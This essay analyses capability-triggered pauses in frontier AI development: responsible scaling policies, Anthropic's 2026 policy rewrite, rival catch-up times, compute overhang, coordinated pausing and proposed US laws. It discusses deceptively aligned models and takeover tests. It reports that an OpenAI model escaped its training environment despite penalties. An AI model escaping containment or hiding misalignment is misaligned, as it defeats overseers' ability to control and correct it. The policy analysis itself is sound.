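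Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy, made the most hopeful case that a pause would protect against undetected flaws. In this scenario, developers would at first rely on tests showing that their models weren't capable of a takeover. For more capable models, they would state in their policies that nobody yet knew what evidence of safety would be enough, and leave that requirement blank. Governments would then turn the policies into law. When models reached the dangerous level, developers would either understand the models' internal workings well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, or have to pause until they did. Having to pause would push them to move resources from scaling into research on those internal workings.

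This plan would protect against hidden flaws better than a pause of fixed length, because time alone would not end it. Work could not resume until *d* was high enough to matter. But the plan works only if the requirement for resuming is left unspecified until the science is ready, and a company under pressure can set a weaker one. Anthropic's current recommendations for the most capable models accept a combination of restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the models' tendencies.

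A reader who reviewed the post in early 2025 thought that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause alone until they were reasonably safe. The reader considered the post's title roughly right only for policies backed by regulation, perhaps international, and noted that even Anthropic had not written the requirements for its next safety level about a year and a half after its first policy. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of the plan. The post does say this, but it means the plan depends on the step that has made the least progress.

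Campos objected to the design itself. In other dangerous industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong and shows that the total risk stays below the limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. In its policy, Anthropic called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive on its own in the real world, without specifying whether that meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Campos also described accidents such as Chernobyl, where a list of known threats would not have included the failure because engineers had not thought it possible.

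One could object that regulators can put numbers on a reactor because engineers understand reactors, and nobody understands AI models that well. Campos agreed that the gap was large but pointed out that the nuclear industry began making such estimates in the 1970s, when it understood its own rare failures poorly, and improved with practice. The illustrative calculation gives some support to Campos's view. Even with invented numbers, it shows that a two-week pause achieves little unless people find flaws very quickly, which is easy to miss when people talk only of "additional time". But it doesn't establish the actual risk, and a regulator would be wrong to treat the invented numbers as measurements.

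Campos had also asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's third level would cause human extinction. Several gave figures above 1 percent, some as high as 5. No such catastrophe has happened since May 2025, when Anthropic began treating models as possibly belonging to that level, but this is little evidence against the estimates, because even at 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through a year and a half safely would be about 93 percent.

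A supporter of scaling policies, replying to Campos, agreed that existing policies fell short. But the supporter expected that putting them into law would make stronger rules easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep creating new opportunities to pass them. Campos feared that there would be too little time for later revisions, and that policymakers would take the name "responsible scaling" to mean that somebody had the risk under control.

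### Could good policies cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano made the most specific claim in the debate, that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. Christiano reasoned that developers would probably see strong signs of dangerous abilities before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead them either to manage the danger or to pause. Christiano didn't think this was enough. If the risk of extinction started at 10 percent, 1 percent would remain, and Christiano thought it reasonable to complain that a company causing such a risk was not "responsible".

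A commenter called the tenfold figure "wild" and thought the outcome depended mostly on how hard alignment turned out to be. Even perfect tests, the commenter thought, would lead to a pause of a few years at most. A few more years won't be enough to solve alignment if it is very hard, and developers may solve it without the pause if it is fairly easy.

Christiano answered that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult, and that the tenfold figure assumed international regulation. The standards would have to classify more than 90 percent of unsafe systems as unsafe, but they wouldn't have to classify every system correctly. The commenter thought that 90 percent was too low, and that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause. After some discussion, the commenter raised their estimate from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25, which is a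 cut in risk of a fifth.

The illustrative calculation helps explain the gap between the two figures, although Christiano's covers all catastrophic risk from AI and includes the effect of better safeguards. At a discovery rate of 0.05 per month, a pause must last about four and a half months to cut the risk by a factor of 1.25, and 46 months to cut it by a factor of ten. If half of the flaws are undetectable by any method, a pause without containment can cut the risk by at most a factor of two. If people miss the trigger in one case out of ten, a tenfold cut requires everything else to work perfectly. Christiano's figure therefore seems possible only with long pauses, strong safeguards and reliable triggers together, which is roughly what Christiano meant by a very good policy.

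Christiano also disagreed that undetected failures are the main danger. Managing a risk seemed extremely difficult even after people had noticed it, and Christiano expected almost all of the harm to come from failing to manage known risks. Some events in 2026 fit this view. In September, for example, an OpenAI model got out of its training environment even though the company knew about this kind of behaviour and was already penalising it. If Christiano is right, the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that developers always fix the flaws they find, and work on repairs and containment may be worth more than a longer search for flaws.

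### What later experience adds

After more than two years, it is still unclear how much the policies reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues describe the policies' effectiveness as uncertain. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, there are no standardised external audits, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept them unevenly. The policies also still tend to lack the numerical limits on risk that Campos asked for.

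Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies. He says the pressure to build protections partly succeeded in one case, by making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without the policy. Many teams had to cooperate, and he says a public goal gave them a reason to. The example concerns misuse by people, not a hidden flaw in a model, but it suggests that the threat of a pause can produce better containment even if the pause never comes.

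The threat also created a perverse incentive. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he maintains that Anthropic had not made unreasonable decisions. GovAI describes the same incentive. It links two numbers that the table treats as separate. Promising a longer pause increases *L*, but it may also increase the share of cases in which the company doesn't admit that the trigger has gone off. If a 24-month pause made the company miss the trigger three quarters of the time, the remaining risk would be 2.48 percent, which is higher than with a six-month pause whose trigger it never missed.

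Evidence about a model's danger can also take longer to gather than most pauses last. Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons advice in May 2025. More than nine months later, and after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In that case the threat was known and clear, and people were assigned to study it. A search for a flaw that nobody has described would probably take longer. At the illustrative rate of discovery, a six-week pause like the one Anthropic has planned for its next generation of models would reduce a 3 percent risk to 2.8 percent.

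## Can a pause hold while rivals continue?

A fall in risk from 3 to 2.8 percent applies only to the pausing company's models. Its rivals continue to develop their own models, which may also have hidden flaws. Anthropic ended its general commitment to pause in February 2026 because it feared that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

### What one careful company can achieve

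Suppose five companies are each about to train a model, and each model carries a separate 3 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14.1 percent. If one company stops for good, the chance falls to 11.5 percent. That company bears the full loss from stopping but removes less than a fifth of the risk. If the other four then hurry to win its customers, and the risk from each rises to 3.7 percent, the total chance returns to about 14 percent.

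Pausing is a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A binding agreement would solve the problem if all the companies had these preferences. Karnofsky doubts that they do. In the post explaining Anthropic's new policy, he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A company that would rather race even if everyone else stopped has no reason to sign an agreement, so only a government could hold it back.

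Karnofsky also expected that if Anthropic paused alone to raise the alarm, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the political climate of the time, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. One reader objected to his division of developers into cautious and incautious. The reader argued that caution depends on what a company does, so a developer that keeps pace with a reckless rival is no longer cautious.

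A careful company may still influence the others. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This influence is strongest for the leading company, so a company that fell behind during a long pause would lose some of it. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead also draws its rivals into a faster race.

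### Was the old promise a commitment?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing. Anthropic employees had told Habryka more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus's crew bound him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Habryka answered that a company that can rewrite a promise at any time has not made a commitment. In the end, a pause depends on whether the company's leaders still think it is a good idea.

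Hubinger replied that the old text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether it could be changed was a separate matter. But his plan required governments to turn such policies into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

Karnofsky answered that he had never proposed that companies should pause alone regardless of what others did. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he suggested an escape clause that would let a developer stop following its commitments if someone who ignored them was close to building more capable models. METR's 2023 explanation of scaling policies had a similar clause, but a developer that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky expected lasting protection to come from regulation, and thought voluntary policies would help build agreement on what to regulate.

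Habryka accepted this account of Karnofsky's own views and said the complaint was about what other employees had said. The old policy also allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. From version 2.0, the company could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

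But Anthropic didn't use either exit in February 2026. It rewrote the policy before, by its own account, the situation it feared had arisen. Unlike an escape clause, a general power to rewrite the policy doesn't restrict when a company may leave or require it to explain itself. Karnofsky's reply therefore doesn't answer Habryka's objection, at least as a criticism of Anthropic.

A promise that a company can rewrite may still change what it does, because missing a target it has publicly called necessary for safety is embarrassing. Karnofsky was relying on this embarrassment rather than on ironclad commitments. But embarrassment has limits. Karnofsky thought the next thresholds would have required protection against state-backed attackers, and that Anthropic could not achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Rewriting the policy harmed the company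 far less than either would have.

Habryka and Karnofsky also disagree about what would have worked better. Habryka thinks that people worried about AI should have asked policymakers to slow it down directly, for example through liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. Karnofsky replied that attempts to slow AI down had made no progress, while company policies had at least shaped parts of California's AI safety law and the EU's Code of Practice.

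### Would past thresholds already have been crossed?

To address the problem of shifting promises, another LessWrong writer proposed "retroactive if-then commitments": imagine the thresholds that a careful person would have written in 2020, and act now as if companies had adopted them. One threshold would have been a model that appears deceptive or pretends to be aligned. The writer argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all the conditions on such a list. The writer concludes that developers should pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have fully put them in place.

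The argument concerns a real weakness, since people who set a threshold just beyond current models can find reasons to move it once models get close. Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint", which might look like an example.

However, Anthropic explained that change by saying it had learned more about the threat, and people in 2020 knew much less about which abilities would be dangerous. Someone who writes the list today also knows which milestones models have passed, and can choose those. The proposed condition for resuming may also never be met, because safety researchers may never agree. The idea is more useful as a check on companies that relax a threshold than as a rule for when to stop. Those companies should have to show what they have learned since they set the threshold.

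### How long before rivals catch up?

Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by *L* months. If the developer stops and the rival continues at the usual pace, the rival catches up after *L* months. More generally, if the rival moves at *r* times the usual pace and the developer at *s* times, the lead lasts *L* ÷ (*r* − *s*) months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) compared the best closed models with models whose weights anyone can download. On general benchmarks, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer gap for hacking skills. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

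The table's last column applies the earlier illustrative discovery rate, a little under 5 percent a month, to a 3 percent risk. Its values are also illustrative and show only how the numbers relate.

| Follower | Lead | Pausing company's remaining risk if it stops for that long |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | 2.58% |
| Ergo | 6 months | 2.22% |
| Open-weight models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 2.22% to 2.11% |
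| Chinese developers, at the top of Amodei's range | 12 months | 1.65% |

A lead over another American company is probably shorter than most of these. Constantin quotes Amodei's remark that such companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which Amodei gave as a reason for calling Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead if the company made no progress during the delay. But other improvements continue while pretraining is delayed. If these supply half the usual progress, a three-month lead lasts six months. If the company stops completely and its rival speeds up by half, the same lead lasts two months.

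These estimates are rough for other reasons too. Raschka compared public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so their real lead may be longer. Followers also learn from what the leader publishes, so a pause by the leader may slow them down. Catching up is easier than pulling ahead, because a company that is behind can copy known methods instead of finding new ones. Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which Chinese developers would need to move far past the paused company.

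A company with a normal lead could pause for eleven days or six weeks and still be ahead, but it probably couldn't if it paused alone for a year. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads would also end if it lost its lead.

A short pause can still be worthwhile when the danger is misuse. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. If models that anyone can download stay six to seven months behind in hacking skills, one comparable to Astra would appear around March or April 2027. Nobody could recall it after publication. A pause at OpenAI wouldn't prevent its release, but defenders with access to Astra before then could use it to find and repair flaws.

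### The overhang objection

A pause in training doesn't stop chip factories, and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. When training restarts, a developer could apply all of these gains at once. AI policy researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang, and worry that it would make AI abilities jump after a pause instead of growing gradually.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same hardware can do 6^(*m*/12) times as much after *m* months. The increase is about 2.4 times over six months, 1.2 times over Anthropic's six-week delay, and 1.07 times over a 14-day wait.

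New hardware adds to this. If a developer's computing power also triples each year, its next model could use about 4.2 times as much effective compute after a six-month halt, and 18 times as much after a one-year halt. In the earlier buffer example, the threshold was 600 units and a model had just passed its test at 99. After six months, its successor would reach about 420 units, still below the threshold. After a year, it would reach about 1,780, almost three times the threshold, with no intermediate model to test.

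OpenAI may have produced a small overhang by accident, if gw is right that catching up caused the sudden fall in its pretraining loss in 2026.

Defenders of pauses can answer that a jump normally returns progress to where it would have been without the pause, so dangerous abilities arrive no sooner. The jump is harmful because it skips the steps in between, when people could have noticed problems in weaker models.

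A developer can restore those steps with a resume condition that limits each new model to twice the effective compute of the last and requires tests after each one. Returning from a six-month halt would then take two or three models instead of one. A company whose rivals have caught up will be reluctant to go this slowly, so the rule would work best if it applied to the rivals too.

The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. Researchers test algorithms by training models with them, so a pause that includes large experiments should also slow algorithmic progress. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed that once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, policy would encourage companies to move computing power and staff into running and applying existing models, or into research that makes further automation safer. The chips would still exist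 afterwards, but safeguards would also have developed in the meantime.

The value of a pause depends on its timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the problems researchers want to understand, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky similarly thinks a global pause in 2023 would have sacrificed valuable research and prevented almost no catastrophic risk.

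These replies answer the objection fairly well for a pause of a few months, but less well for one that stops training for years while chips accumulate. Overhang is also mainly a problem for pauses that everyone joins. When one company pauses alone, its rivals keep building the intermediate models, and the world sees them.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme in which a discovery at one company stops work at the others. It has five steps:

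1. Developers or outside evaluators test leading models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, by showing such an ability, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the ability, and the developers put suitable safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds.

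The paper describes four versions of a pause, which differ in what makes a company stop. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

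Under any of these versions, OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical should have led other companies to stop related cybersecurity work, but OpenAI restricted only its own. The scheme would largely solve the problem of rivals catching up during a pause, at least among participating companies. However, an alarming test result at any one of them, even a false alarm, could stop work at all of them.

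An agreement between competitors to stop work may also break competition law, as the paper warned. Amodei's September essay likewise describes some useful forms of coordination as legally challenging without government support. A law requiring the pause would avoid this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

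Anthropic asked for increasingly strong government powers during 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company's growing reliance on AI to develop AI. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's peers around the world agreed to it and somebody could enforce it.

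That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Whether a model had to be tested would therefore depend on its training compute and the company's size, but its release could be blocked only if it was found to be dangerous.

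By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training inside companies as well as releases. Parekh lists the five principles he proposed for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could stop both their training and their release.
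- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment if safety and security had not kept up.

The last principle comes closest to a legally enforced capability-triggered pause. To slow frontier AI development, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on research, but he prefers blocking the training of more capable models until their safeguards are adequate.

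A limit on computing is easier to check, but it treats careful and careless companies alike. It also loosens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a fixed amount of computing can do six times as much after a year. Blocking training until safeguards are ready avoids both problems, but somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are ready.

Amodei still calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's own 14-day wait far too short and compares it to slowing down a little in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver has to stop. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from the levels Häggström fears,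 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add a more serious 12 to 18 months.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a proposal that Altman and Brockman, two of its leaders, had written, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) presents the proposal as an agreement between AI companies, which would measure progress partly by perplexity.

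*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent body judges the safeguards, because a company that couldn't satisfy that body would have to stop. But the criticism is fair if companies judge their own safeguards, because a limit that moves whenever a company declares itself ready wouldn't stop anyone.

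In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karnofsky has used a similar fact to argue the opposite, that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose ending it without a winner. Both views can be right because a leader gives up more by stopping but also gains if everyone else stops behind it. Its offer is therefore more convincing when an outsider sets the terms.

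### China

An American law would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not the developers of Kimi. On the figures above, a pause by all American companies could last three to twelve months before a Chinese developer caught up.

Amodei proposes combining slower development with tighter controls on exports to China and talks with its government. In his November essay he welcomed a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use the hotline to tell the other about a dangerous discovery, but the hotline doesn't oblige either of them to stop. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, and he supports three bills on exports and chip security for this purpose. The argument is stronger for delays of weeks or a few months than for a long halt, which would need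 China's agreement or much more effective controls.

An earlier plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* now suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A country that already inspects its own developers would at least have experienced inspectors and something to offer in a negotiation.

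### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which fits Amodei's view that federal rules should be a minimum.

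| Proposal | What could trigger a halt | What could stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government finds a model dangerous | That model | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Its release, until the government approves | Approval comes before release, when staff may already be using the model |
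| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government finds a model dangerous, or requires slower growth in capabilities | That model, or the pace of development | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei proposed. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. Mowshowitz considers liability essential but not enough on its own. Liability also applies mainly after the harm, so it could encourage a company to pause but wouldn't specify when.

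The draft has one Republican supporter. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. Even if he signed the SAFE AI Act that month, most of its measures would not begin until around July 2028. If a given computer becomes six times as effective for training each year, it would by then be about 15 times as effective as when the law passed.

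### Does any existing law compel a halt?

No American law requires a developer to stop training when a model reaches a set level of ability. The AI Futures Project nonetheless believes the US government could already require companies to slow frontier development with almost no preparation. One commenter replied that no law allowed this.

An episode in June 2026 gives each of them some support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the Commerce Department, citing unspecified national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that the department used export controls to force the withdrawal of both models. They were unavailable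 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. The government thus stopped use of the models without a new law, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training others, and no published threshold triggered the order.

The EU comes closer to a general rule. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, signing is voluntary, and the company makes the first judgement. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but that would not necessarily end training elsewhere.

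California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A promise to pause can therefore be legally binding while it remains in a company's framework. The company can still change the framework, and it then has to follow only the new version. California requires it to publish its reasons for the change.
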